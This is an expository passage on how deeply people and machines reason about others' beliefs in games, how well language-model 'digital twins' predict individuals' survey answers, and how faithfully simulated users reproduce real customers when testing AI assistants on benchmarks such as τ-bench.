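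A negotiator's gain also depended on whether his rival reasoned as deeply as he did. On the fixed board, two zero-order negotiators gained about 15.0 points each and the responder gained 21.4. When both negotiators were second-order, they gained 14.4 each and the responder gained 28.1. Each second-order negotiator expected a generous offer from his rival and made a more generous one himself, so their reasoning benefited the responder instead of them.

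### How deep can people go?

Some psychologists have concluded that people can follow far more levels than these games suggest. In their tests, people read a story and judged statements about what one character thinks another thinks, and most seemed to manage four or five levels (orders of theory of mind). *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?* (Wilson, Hruby and colleagues, 2023) identifies a flaw in these tests. One nine-level statement was false, but so were 14 of the 16 shorter versions made by dropping levels from one end or the other. A reader who lost track after two levels would therefore usually have answered correctly and been credited with following all nine.

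Wilson and colleagues wrote new stories in which the characters disagree more. One question asks where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks a drawing is. It had seven possible answers, and most ways of working through fewer than five levels led to a wrong one. In their first study, people answered 80% of five-level questions correctly with the old stories and 17% with the new ones, even though the story stayed on the screen.

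In a second study with only the new stories, 30 people got 15% of the level-five questions right, when guessing would have given 14.3%. Another 30 people got 45% right. They could earn a £10 bonus, were encouraged to take their time and use pen and paper, and worked up to level five one level at a time. The study can't separate the effects of the money, the time and the strategy. Even with all three, 19 of the 30 people answered correctly at level five on one story and only 8 did on the other, and a majority answered correctly on both stories only at levels one and two.

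The number of possibilities helps explain the difficulty. With $A$ people and $L$ possible locations, the number of chains of belief at level $R$ is

$$AL\,(AL - L)^{R-1}.$$

Two people and two locations give 4 possibilities at level one and 64 at level five. With three people, the numbers are 6 and 1,536.

Estimates of depth from games are uncertain because they depend on what level-0 players are assumed to do. In the game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, a guess of 22 takes two steps of reasoning if level-0 players tend to pick 50, but only one if they tend to pick 33. De Weerd and colleagues cite an average of about 0.5 steps, well below the 1.5 estimated by Camerer and colleagues. Different assumptions about level 0 may explain some of the difference.

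Richer level-0 rules fit people's choices better, but they can create a new problem if they contain hidden reasoning about others. Wright and Leyton-Brown propose testing for this by changing only the other players' payoffs. If an agent's behaviour never changes in response, in any game, the agent isn't taking their incentives into account. They prove that a rule is free of strategic reasoning, in their sense, if it gives each outcome a single score, independently of the other outcomes, and then chooses using only those scores.

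### Answering a question and using the answer

Tests of language models can have the same flaw as the old stories. A model that answers "false" to every long chain of beliefs will seem to reason deeply if most of the shortened chains are false too. A better test has a different correct answer at each depth. It also helps to count a scenario as passed only if every answer about it is correct, as in the 2026 comparison of recent models with people described earlier.

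Questions about nested beliefs test only whether a player can work out what each order predicts. The agents in the rock-paper-scissors simulations also estimated which order the opponent was using and chose the best response. A language model that can explain why perfect reasoners would all guess 0 in the two-thirds game would still have lost Nagel's first round if it had guessed 0 itself.

Gemini-Pro answered far more questions than it completed tasks in *EnactToM*, which suggests that this gap is large in practice. But the tasks also required planning and communication, so some of the failures may have come from those rather than from not using the beliefs.

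### One step ahead of whom?

Against a single opponent who reasons at a fixed depth, an agent needs to reason only one step further, as is commonly argued. Suppose rock is the obvious first choice in rock-paper-scissors, so level 0 plays rock, level 1 paper, level 2 scissors and level 3 rock again. Against a level-1 opponent, level 2 wins every round and level 3 loses every round. An agent capable of level-3 reasoning avoids this loss if it can also reason at every lower level, provided it can tell which level to use. If most people stop at two steps, a machine that can take three can reason deeply enough to play against most of them, and further effort would be better spent on finding out how many steps a particular opponent takes.

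The rule fails in a mixed population, where there is no single depth to exceed. Suppose that 40% of opponents are at level 0, 35% at level 1 and 25% at level 2, and that a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. A level-1 player, who plays paper, averages 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. Level 2 averages −0.05 and level 3 averages −0.10. Level 1 is therefore the best choice, even though 60% of the opponents are at level 1 or higher.

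Learning opponents cause a different problem, since their depth of reasoning can change while the agent is still estimating it. This is why the third-order agents lost their advantage. People's depth can change too. De Weerd, Broers and Verbrugge (2015) report in *Savvy software agents can encourage the use of second-order theory of mind* that playing against software can lead human negotiators to reason more deeply. An estimate of how people reason with one another may therefore be too low for people who know they are facing a capable machine.

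Machines that play other machines can't rely on their opponents having human limits on depth of reasoning. In any of the four games that de Weerd and colleagues simulated in 2013, an agent that suspects its opponent reasons more deeply than it does can play randomly, which averages a score of zero however deeply the opponent reasons. Random offers don't protect a negotiator in this way, because they are unlikely to suit either side.

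## Does more detail about a person improve predictions of that person?

The level-k model describes only how deeply a player reasons. The opposite approach is to collect as many facts as possible about one person, and language models have made this easy to try. A researcher gives a language model a *persona*, a description of a person, and asks it to answer questions as that person would. When the persona describes a real person in great detail, researchers often call the result a *digital twin*. They can then ask the real person the same questions and compare the answers, which directly tests whether the extra detail helped.

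### Two hours of interview

The best evidence that more detail helps comes from the first version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024). An automated interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. For each person, the language model GPT-4o then read the whole transcript and answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person. Its answers matched the person's own 68.85% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time, so the model was about 85% as accurate as they were at reproducing those answers.

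The model scored 71% on this relative measure when given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology, and 70% when given a short paragraph the person had written about themselves. Much less than two hours of interview would have been enough to beat both, since the model still scored 79% after the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript. It scored 83% with a bullet-point summary, so most of the benefit came from what people said rather than how they said it.

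The later version of the study used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and left out 27 survey questions that resembled questions from the interview. It also tested a persona made of the person's answers to other survey questions. The last column of the table shows the completeness measure described earlier, where 0% matches always predicting the most common answer to each question and 100% matches how consistently people repeat their own answers.

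| What the prediction used | Answers matched | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The person's own retest | 79.5% | 100% |

Dividing by the retest score, as in the 85% figure, makes every method look good. A rule that gives everyone the most common answer would score 59.3/79.5, or 75%. But the interviews also helped a lot by the stricter measure, closing half the gap between that rule and the retest score, while demographics closed almost none of it.

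The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and the model could infer the answer from them for about four in ten. Someone who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. This suggests an interview helps when it covers something related to the question.

### Nineteen new studies

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is a public data set for building digital twins. Over 2,000 Americans answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background, which took each person about two and a half hours. Twins built from these records predicted people's answers to held-back questions 88% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers when retested.

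Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then gave the twins a harder test, using 19 new studies. They invited the same people to take part, and 1,784 did. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. The language model GPT-4.1 read each person's full record, about 128,000 characters long, and answered the same questions.

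They scored the twins on accuracy and correlation. Accuracy was one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale. Correlation, calculated across people for each outcome, measured whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers.

| Persona | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
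| Empty | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding hundreds of a person's answers to their demographics raised the model's accuracy by 0.002, which was not statistically significant, but it raised the correlation between predicted and actual answers by about a third. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen with two demographically similar people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both, while a model given their full records might predict 3 and 5. Both models miss each rating by one point, but only the second ranks the two people correctly.

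They identified five ways in which the twins differed from the people:

- *Insufficient individuation.* Twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. A twin's answers were also closer to those of the empty persona than to those of its own human.
- *Stereotyping.* They were closer still to the answers of a persona with only that person's demographics.
- *Representation bias.* Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
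- *Ideological bias.* Twins were more likely than people to think that others can be trusted, and more accepting of algorithms in hiring.
- *Hyper-rationality.* Twins knew facts that their humans didn't and avoided some common errors of judgement. In a new experiment they did not share people's tendency to stick with a default option. They did show it in a famous older experiment, probably because the model had read about the result.

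The evidence for the first two distortions is weaker than it looks. People are inconsistent, so even an ideal prediction would differ somewhat from their answers, whereas two personas run on the same language model share its tendencies. Park and colleagues repeated the comparison, using people's own retest answers as a reference. Their demographic personas agreed with a persona containing no personal information 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. When the personas included the interview and survey answers, they agreed with the persona containing no personal information 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time. People agreed with their own earlier answers 80% of the time.

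Twins can therefore be more like the people they represent than like a generic persona, at least when the model is newer and the questions are close to what the record covers. Most of Peng and colleagues' questions were about topics the records weren't designed to cover.

### Splitting an answer into four parts

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) works out what the different scores measure by splitting each answer into four parts: the average answer to that question, the person's general tendency to answer higher or lower than others, the person's particular response to that question, and noise, which changes when the person answers again.

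Suppose Maria rates three things from 0 to 100:

| | Average answer | Maria's general tendency | Her response to this question | Noise | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 70 | +5 | −30 | +3 | 48 |
| Swimming | 60 | +5 | +10 | −4 | 71 |
| Opera | 30 | +5 | +20 | −1 | 54 |

A predictor that has no information about Maria and always gives the average answer is wrong by 22, 11 and 24 points. Its average error is 19, so its accuracy is 81 out of 100. Maria answers again a month later, and only the noise changes. Her new answers are 43, 79 and 56, which differ from her first answers by 5 points on average, so her retest accuracy is 95. The predictor is 81/95, or 85%, as accurate as Maria herself, even though it would give the same answers for anyone else.

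To measure what a predictor knows about individuals, Ahn and colleagues subtract the average human answer $\bar{z}_i$ to question $i$ from both person $p$'s answer $z_{pi}$ and the prediction $\hat{z}_{pi}$. They then square the correlation between what remains:

$$R^2 = \text{Corr}(z_{pi} - \bar{z}_i,\ \hat{z}_{pi} - \bar{z}_i)^2$$

This is the share of the variation in people's deviations that a straight-line relationship with the predictions can explain. A predictor that always gives the average explains none of it.

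Across 133 outcomes from the 19 studies, GPT-4.1 explained 0.10% of the variance when given an empty persona, 2.19% when given demographics and 4.44% when given the full record. The 4.44% is small, but it reflects real information about individuals, because the figure never rose above 0.036% in 10,000 attempts when Ahn and colleagues paired each person with predictions made for someone else.

Ahn and colleagues recalculated the score of Toubia and colleagues' original twins as 89% of retest accuracy, and the same predictions explained 5.28% of the deviations from the average answer. Both numbers are correct, because only the first includes accuracy that comes from knowing how people in general answer. Always giving the average answer would have scored 92.6% of retest accuracy. It also beat the language model in the three other data sets Ahn and colleagues examined, by 1.1 to 1.9 points out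 of 100.

That comparison is a little unfair to the language model, because the averages came from other people's answers to the same questions, which someone using a twin to avoid paying for a survey wouldn't have. It also doesn't mean that averages alone explain Park and colleagues' 85%, since their interview-based agents matched 10 percentage points more answers than guessing the most common answer did.

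Other results fit the same explanation. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) used a statistical model to predict when a persona would exactly match its human. The most useful predictor was how much answers to the question varied. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that when models predicted answers to personality questionnaires, their average errors were often low while their predictions stayed close to the population average.

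### What the twins miss

Noise accounts for only part of the twins' low score. The people in *Twin-2K-500* answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, and Ahn and colleagues found that 61.2% of the variance in deviations was stable. The twins' 5.28% is about 9% of this test-retest ceiling.

The next table divides the variance into its parts. For each stable part, it also shows how much the twin recovered and how much the person's earlier answer to the same question recovered. The twin had not seen that earlier answer.

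| Part of the deviation | Share of variance | Recovered by the twin | Recovered by the earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tendency | 6.4% | 32% | 88% |
| Response to the particular question | 54.8% | 10% | 58% |
| Noise | 38.8% | – | – |

The earlier answer doesn't recover everything because it is noisy too. Most of the noise (37.5 of the 38.8 points) affects single answers, so an earlier answer should recover about 54.8/(54.8 + 37.5), or 59%, of the question-specific part, close to the measured 58%. If the noise is independent each time, the average of two earlier answers would recover about 75%.

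The largest stable part of a person is thus how she responds to particular questions, which a general description predicts poorly. Knowing that Maria is sociable, 45 and careful with money helps little in predicting whether she likes coffee. The twins did much better when the record was related to the question. They recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 points of question-specific variance on ten questions about which policies people supported, but only 0.4 of 49.7 points on 29 questions unrelated to those policies.

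The same pattern appears in older work in which GPT-3 predicted answers to an American election survey. Its predictions explained 18.75% of the variation in which party people identified with, and 0.05% of the variation in patriotism.

### How real information can make a prediction worse

It seems odd that a twin with some real knowledge of a person can do worse than an average. The reason is that its predictions vary too much for how little it knows. Suppose a predictor gets the average of each question right, its predictions have a correlation $r$ with people's answers, and their standard deviation is $s$ times people's own. Its squared error, relative to always predicting the average, is

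$$1 + s^2 - 2rs.$$

This is below 1 only if $s$ is less than $2r$, and it is lowest when $s$ equals $r$. In the most accurate version of Peng and colleagues' twins, the average correlation was 0.23 and the typical spread was 0.63 of the human spread. The formula gives 1 + 0.40 − 0.29 = 1.11, so these twins would have about 11% more squared error than predicting the average for everyone, even if they got every average right. Shrinking each prediction towards the average until the spread was 0.23 of the human spread would reduce the error to 0.95.

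Peng and colleagues treat the first of the five distortions, the narrow spread of the twins' answers, as a fault, and propose the human spread as a target. That target is right for simulating a population with as many extreme opinions as the real one. For predicting individuals from weak evidence, however, the twins' answers were still too spread out.

Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on examples, can make its simulated people more varied but a worse match for the real ones. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, and the typical spread of its predictions in the new studies rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%. But according to Ahn and colleagues, the fine-tuned model recovered only 1.71 points of question-specific variance, down from 4.31. For a fine-tuned model in the *Twin-2K-500* data, the figure fell from 5.67 points to 0.52.

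Fine-tuning works better when the test resembles the training. One model, trained on 170 social science experiments, explained 7.57% of the deviations in those experiments but only 0.73% in 40 others. An ordinary model without this training explained 1.77% in the same 40. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model on their participants' interviews and answers, including answers to the kinds of tasks they tested it on. The model was as accurate as Claude Opus 5.5 at predicting personality, and its answers were less distorted overall.

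### A few facts given too much weight

*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) reports a related problem in how language models interpret personas. Suchecki and Florès described each of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents from 28 countries to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The models then answered 15 questions about attitudes, on topics such as trust and immigration.

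The facts in a persona accounted for 19% of the variance in people's real answers. In the models' answers, the same facts produced variance equal to 62% of the human total for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini. Suchecki and Florès call this *over-determination*. The models' answers were closer than real people's to the typical answer for someone with that profile, but their correlation with the particular person's answers was only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini.

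The models relied mainly on a few facts, usually those closest in meaning to the question. Personal values, such as how much someone cares about tradition, accounted for over half of what was predictable in Gemini's answers and about a third in people's answers. When the researchers left out the most influential fact, the second most influential took its place for 13 of the 15 questions. A longer persona may therefore just give a model more facts to weigh too heavily.

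Asking the model the same question repeatedly doesn't restore the missing individual differences. The variation between runs was only 12% as large as the differences among people that their personas could not explain. It was also random, so it was unrelated to how any real person differs from others with the same profile.

### When more detail did harm

In some tests, more detailed personas lowered the score. Park and colleagues had participants play five games for real money, including one in which a player decides how much to share with a stranger. The correlation between the model's choices and the participants' was 0.56 or 0.57 when the model was given demographics or a short self-description, and between 0.45 and 0.50 when it was given interviews, survey answers or both, although the drop was not significant for interviews alone. None of the personas predicted choices significantly better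 than predicting the average choice for everyone.

The model's choices in these games were too close to those that would earn the most money, and the extra detail did nothing to correct this. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture what people say they value, which may differ from how they act when being generous means giving something up. The fine-tuned model was instead too generous.

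Which details help also depends on the model. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) compared six language models and found that a persona written as free text helped some and hurt others. It focused on differences between groups, and notes that a richer history can improve predictions of individuals without improving estimates of those differences. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a test on a large collection of psychology experiments, where giving an ordinary chat model a persona did not improve its predictions of individuals.

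Extra detail can also push predictions in one direction. DAPLab, a Columbia University research group that worked on the twins, reports a "blue-shift", in which richer persona descriptions produced more progressive answers. Such an error doesn't cancel out over many people, so it could mislead someone who only wants to predict a population's vote. However, in Park and colleagues' study, personas with interviews and survey answers had almost no political lean (0.01 standard deviations towards the conservative side).

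### Missing information or poor use of it?

Ahn and colleagues tested whether the records lack the information that determines people's answers, in which case better models won't help, or whether the models use the records poorly. They applied *ridge regression* to the same records that the twins had used. This standard statistical method predicts an answer from a weighted sum of facts and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting noise.

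| Data | Language model | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| The 19 new studies | 4.44% | 9.00% |
| *Twin-2K-500* | 5.28% | 15.35% |

The records therefore contain at least two or three times as much information about individuals as the language models used. But the regression learned its weights from other people's answers to the same question, so it could detect, for instance, that anxious people dislike a certain advertisement. The language models had to infer such connections from general knowledge. The comparison doesn't show that anyone could have extracted the extra information without those answers.

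Other evidence suggests that models make poor use of the details they are given about a person. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a method that learns which of a person's earlier answers matter for each task and gives the model a compact persona based on them. Replacing the full survey transcript with this persona raised the share of answers that a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, got exactly right from 57.3% to 62.3% in one round of data and from 55.8% to 62.6% in another. The persona was derived from the same survey histories, so the model evidently failed to find or weigh the relevant parts when given the full transcript.

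Even so, most of the shortfall probably comes from missing information. Of the 61.2 points of stable variance in *Twin-2K-500*, the language model explained about 5 and the regression about 15. Some of the 46 points the regression left unexplained may come from patterns too complicated for a weighted sum, but many must come from facts that no question in the record covered, such as Maria's dislike of coffee.

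Changing the language model has made little difference so far. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Centaur and two versions of Gemini, and none explained more of the deviations than GPT-4.1. With the same interviews, GPT-4o matched 68.85% of survey answers in 2024 and Claude Opus 5.5 matched 69.4% in the later version. The later version used slightly different questions, which people answered less consistently, so the real improvement was probably somewhat larger than half a percentage point.

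### Paying for a record or asking a question

A correlation of 0.2 can still be useful for a decision that depends on how people rank and not on their exact answers. For example, a charity might be able to telephone only 100 of its 1,000 supporters and want the ones most willing to donate. The top tenth of a bell curve averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. If predictions and willingness both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of $r$, the top tenth by prediction will be on average $1.755r$ standard deviations more willing than the mean, or about 0.35 when $r$ is 0.2.

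The charity would gain 0.25 standard deviations over calling people at random if it used demographics, given the correlation that Peng and colleagues found, and 0.35 if it used the full record of answers to 500 general questions. It would gain 1.07, about three times as much as with the full record, if it used an earlier answer to the same question and the correlation were 0.61, as it is between repeated answers in *Twin-2K-500*.

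Each person spent about two and a half hours providing the full record, and Park and colleagues paid participants $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. They recommend collecting this much information only when it is likely to have many different uses and the interview covers the right subject. A charity that already knows what it wants to predict can ask people about that directly.

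## How realistic a simulated user must be to test an AI assistant

To find out how well its customer-service assistant works with real customers, a company would have to recruit people to chat with it, and recruit them again after every change. Many developers therefore use a *user simulator*, a program (now usually a language model) that plays the user. Unlike a digital twin, which has to answer as one particular person would, a user simulator usually only has to behave like a plausible customer.

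Simulated users are cheap and can make the same request as often as a developer likes. Developers also use them to train assistants. In *MUA-RL* (2025), an assistant learns by trial and error while talking to a simulated user.

### One exchange at an online shop

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind, with 115 tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline. The assistant can look up and change database records, and must follow a written policy. A language model plays the customer, using instructions that the assistant never sees.

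In one task, the customer is Yusuf Rossi, who wants to exchange two items from an order. He wants a keyboard with clicky switches and a thermostat that works with Google Home. He would like a full-size keyboard with a coloured backlight but will accept one with no backlight, and he wants to deal with everything in one go. In the published run, the assistant was OpenAI's GPT-4o:

1. The simulated Yusuf asks to make "a couple of exchanges". He won't give his email address, so the assistant identifies him by his name and postcode.
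2. He describes the keyboard he wants but doesn't mention the thermostat. The exact model is out of stock, and he chooses one with no backlight.
3. He confirms his choice, and the assistant records the exchange.
4. He then brings up the thermostat. The assistant finds a suitable one, but the system rejects the exchange because it allows only one per order. The assistant transfers him to a human colleague.

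A program scores the run by comparing the database with the only correct outcome, a single exchange that includes both items. It also checks that the assistant gave the customer any facts the task required. This run scores 0. Yao and colleagues blame the assistant, whose policy required it to make sure the customer had listed everything. But the simulated customer also contributed to the failure by describing one item at a time. If he had described both in his first message, the same assistant would probably have passed.

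### Four kinds of fidelity

A simulated user can differ from real users in *style*, such as how long and polite its messages are, and in *information*, meaning what it reveals, when, and what it leaves out. It can also make different *decisions*, such as whether to accept an offer, refuse it or leave. A set of simulated users can also have the wrong *spread* of behaviour. If half of real customers are curt and half are chatty, a simulator that is always moderately talkative matches the average but resembles neither group.

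Test designers have often left out some realistic user behaviour. According to *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), only 2 of 11 earlier tests gave their simulated users emotional behaviour. τ-bench fixes the customer's goal in advance, so Yusuf, a simulated customer, can't change his mind and keep his old keyboard.

### Replacing the simulator with people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in τ-bench tasks. Three separate groups each completed all 165 tasks, and 31 simulators did the same tasks with the same assistant, GPT-5.2.

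The researchers combined six comparisons into a *User-Sim Index* from 0 to 100. Four of them cover behaviour: style, information, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. For each feature of behaviour, such as the share of polite messages, they calculated

$$\text{match} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

where $M$ is the simulator's figure and $H$ is the human one. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, which is a match of 48. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% for people, a match of 7.

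The fifth comparison, of outcomes, groups tasks by difficulty and averages the gap between the assistant's success rates with the simulator and with people. The sixth compares the ratings that people and simulators gave the assistant afterwards. The index is the plain average of all six.

| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Errors | Outcomes | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
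| Other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 89.9 | 75.1 | 61.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models. More capable models were not reliably more faithful. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 points below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash, although newer models tended to score higher within OpenAI's GPT series.

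Simulated customers were generally more cooperative than people. In one task, a person identified himself with only his name and postcode and took eight messages to return an air purifier. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, wrote full, friendly sentences and needed three messages. When the assistant made mistakes, people sometimes became blunt or accusing, while simulators tended to politely suggest trying something else. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

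Simulators were also more positive than people. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's ratings with people's ratings of the same conversations. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human the assistant seemed were higher by 55% of the scale, and its overall ratings were higher by 18%, but it rated task completion slightly lower than people did.

The index gives all six parts equal weight, so a low score can hide accurate outcomes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of the lowest indexes, but its outcomes were as close to people's as those of another group of people. A simulator can apparently sound very unlike a customer and still give about the right success rates. But the outcome measure averages over tasks of similar difficulty, so errors on individual tasks may cancel out.

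Telling a simulator to behave more like a person can make it worse. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But its share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

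### Customers who lose interest

The people in this study were also playing a role. Someone paid to play a customer returning an air purifier has no reason to decide that the return isn't worth the trouble. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) therefore used 2,790 real conversations between an automated sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents looking for a partner for their child. The customer paid in 793 of these conversations.

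Chen stopped 374 of these conversations at up to three points and asked a language model to write the customer's next message, given the conversation so far and a profile of the customer. Another language model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). On average, the simulated messages were 0.09 of a stage keener than the real ones for customers who eventually bought, and 0.40 keener for those who didn't. In one case, the real customer wrote "Busy" and the simulated one asked how much the service cost.

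Chen calls the missing quality *decision fidelity* and tried to improve it by telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. The simulator then overstated non-buyers' interest by only 0.10 of a stage, but understated buyers' interest by 0.19. The gap between the groups hardly changed, and Chen concludes that the instruction had only shifted the error.

But even a perfect simulator would show such a gap, because it is given only the conversation, while a customer also knows how interested she is. Suppose 100 customers have had identical conversations so far. Fifty now reply that they are busy, and they never buy. The other fifty ask about the price and later buy. A perfect simulator would write each reply half the time, whichever customer it was replacing. It would seem too keen in place of the non-buyers and not keen enough in place of the buyers, even though it reproduced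 the group's mix of replies exactly.

The average over all customers in the full data set, about 72% of whom did not buy, is a fairer test. With that weighting, the ordinary simulator was 0.31 of a stage too keen, and the one with permission to lose interest was 0.02 too keen. The excess enthusiasm was therefore real, but giving the simulator that permission may have removed most of it on average. For whole conversations, a simulated customer also needs a level of interest that persists from one message to the next. Chen suggests controlling how cooperative the simulator is with a separate model of willingness.

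### Too little variety

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the spread of behaviour among real and simulated users. The researchers took 5,000 real ChatGPT conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and gave each user's goal to 24 simulators. A language model described how the user behaved in every conversation, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into 500 groups. If simulated users behaved like real ones, each group would contain a similar share of the real conversations and of the simulated ones.

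The measure of the difference is zero when the shares are identical. Two sets of real users with similar goals scored 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest simulator for coding, scored 0.246 for coding and 0.466 for writing. It rarely produced the terse, businesslike messages that many real users send, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that real users seldom showed. Some of the gap may come from the assistants, since the real users talked to ChatGPT and the simulated users talked to a newer model, Qwen3.5.

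Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to simulate the user in each conversation helped a little, reducing the coding score to 0.226. Many simulators behaved much like one another, so a result that holds for several of them may not hold for people.

An average success rate can also hide differences between groups of users. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people do 18 τ-bench shop tasks with GPT-4o as the assistant. They chose tasks on which GPT-4o averaged a 50% success rate with simulated customers. With real people, it succeeded 50.6% of the time for white Americans who spoke Standard American English, close to the simulated rate, but 39.4% of the time for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English.

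### Simulated users that break their instructions

A test can also go wrong because the simulated user doesn't follow its instructions. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) checked for this on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, covering telecoms, airlines, shops and banking. Seven language models played the user, and GPT-5.5 was always the assistant. Claude Opus 4.8 turned each user's private instructions into about six requirements and checked every conversation against them. A simulated user passed only if it met them all.

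In 24.4% of the runs where the assistant succeeded, the simulated user had broken at least one requirement. This rate makes the simulator look less reliable than it was, because breaking a single requirement counts as failing the run. A simulator that met each of six requirements 95% of the time, independently, would still fail 26% of its runs. But the checker missed some errors. In 54 telecoms runs, the user left out an action the task required, and 23 of those runs passed every check.

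The most common breach was giving information before the assistant asked for it. One simulated user opened with its name and phone number, which the assistant should have had to request. The assistant's success rate was only 4 percentage points lower on average when such breaches occurred. But in successful runs with this breach, the assistant made about one fewer lookup or change to records, so the test was easier in a way the success rate didn't reflect.

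Other breaches mattered more. When the simulated user abandoned or changed its goal, the assistant's success rate fell by 52 points. In another telecoms run, the simulated user wrote that it was turning off its phone's airplane mode but never did.

### Training a model to be the user

Most simulators are assistants told to play a user, and their training as assistants makes them worse at it. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, instead trained a model on the users' side of about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations. Given the conversation so far and a short summary of what the user wanted, the model learned to predict the user's next message or the end of the conversation.

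The result, UserLM-8b, is a small model, but it fixed several faults. The table compares it with GPT-4o playing the user.

| Measure | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in first messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Words copied from the summary of the goal | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Ending conversations at the right time (0–100) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Staying in the user's role | 38.9% | 94.0% | – |
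| Keeping to its goal when the assistant suggests another | 71.0% | 94.7% | – |

Naous and colleagues tested whether a simulator stayed in role by having it ask the assistant a multiple-choice question. The assistant replied that it didn't know and asked the simulator for the answer. As the simulator, GPT-4o usually dropped the user role and tried to answer. The smaller GPT-4o mini stayed in role 80.2% of the time, so this is another case where the better assistant simulated a user less well.

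GPT-4o's success rate as an assistant on maths and coding problems was 57.4% when UserLM-8b simulated the user and 74.6% when GPT-4o did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as more realistic, but they had no success rate with human users to compare it with. UserLM-8b revealed about three-quarters of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and often added requirements that were not in the task. Some of the assistant's failures may therefore have occurred because the task it received was incomplete or harder.

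UserLM-8b also did poorly when Zhou and colleagues used it in τ-bench, with an index of 62.0. It sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent, and it gave nearly twice as many order numbers and similar details per message as people did. This looks like distribution shift, since the model was trained on people's chats with a general assistant, and customers returning orders behave differently. Zhou and colleagues instead blame its limited ability to follow complicated instructions.

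### Ranking assistants, estimating success and training

The fidelity a simulator needs depends on what a developer uses it for. Choosing the better of two assistants takes the least, because an error that raises both scores equally leaves their order unchanged. The order can change if the simulator removes a difficulty that only one of them handles well. Suppose one assistant asks for missing details and another never does:

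| Assistant | Success with people | Success with a simulator that volunteers everything |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for missing details | 70% | 76% |
| Never asks | 50% | 78% |

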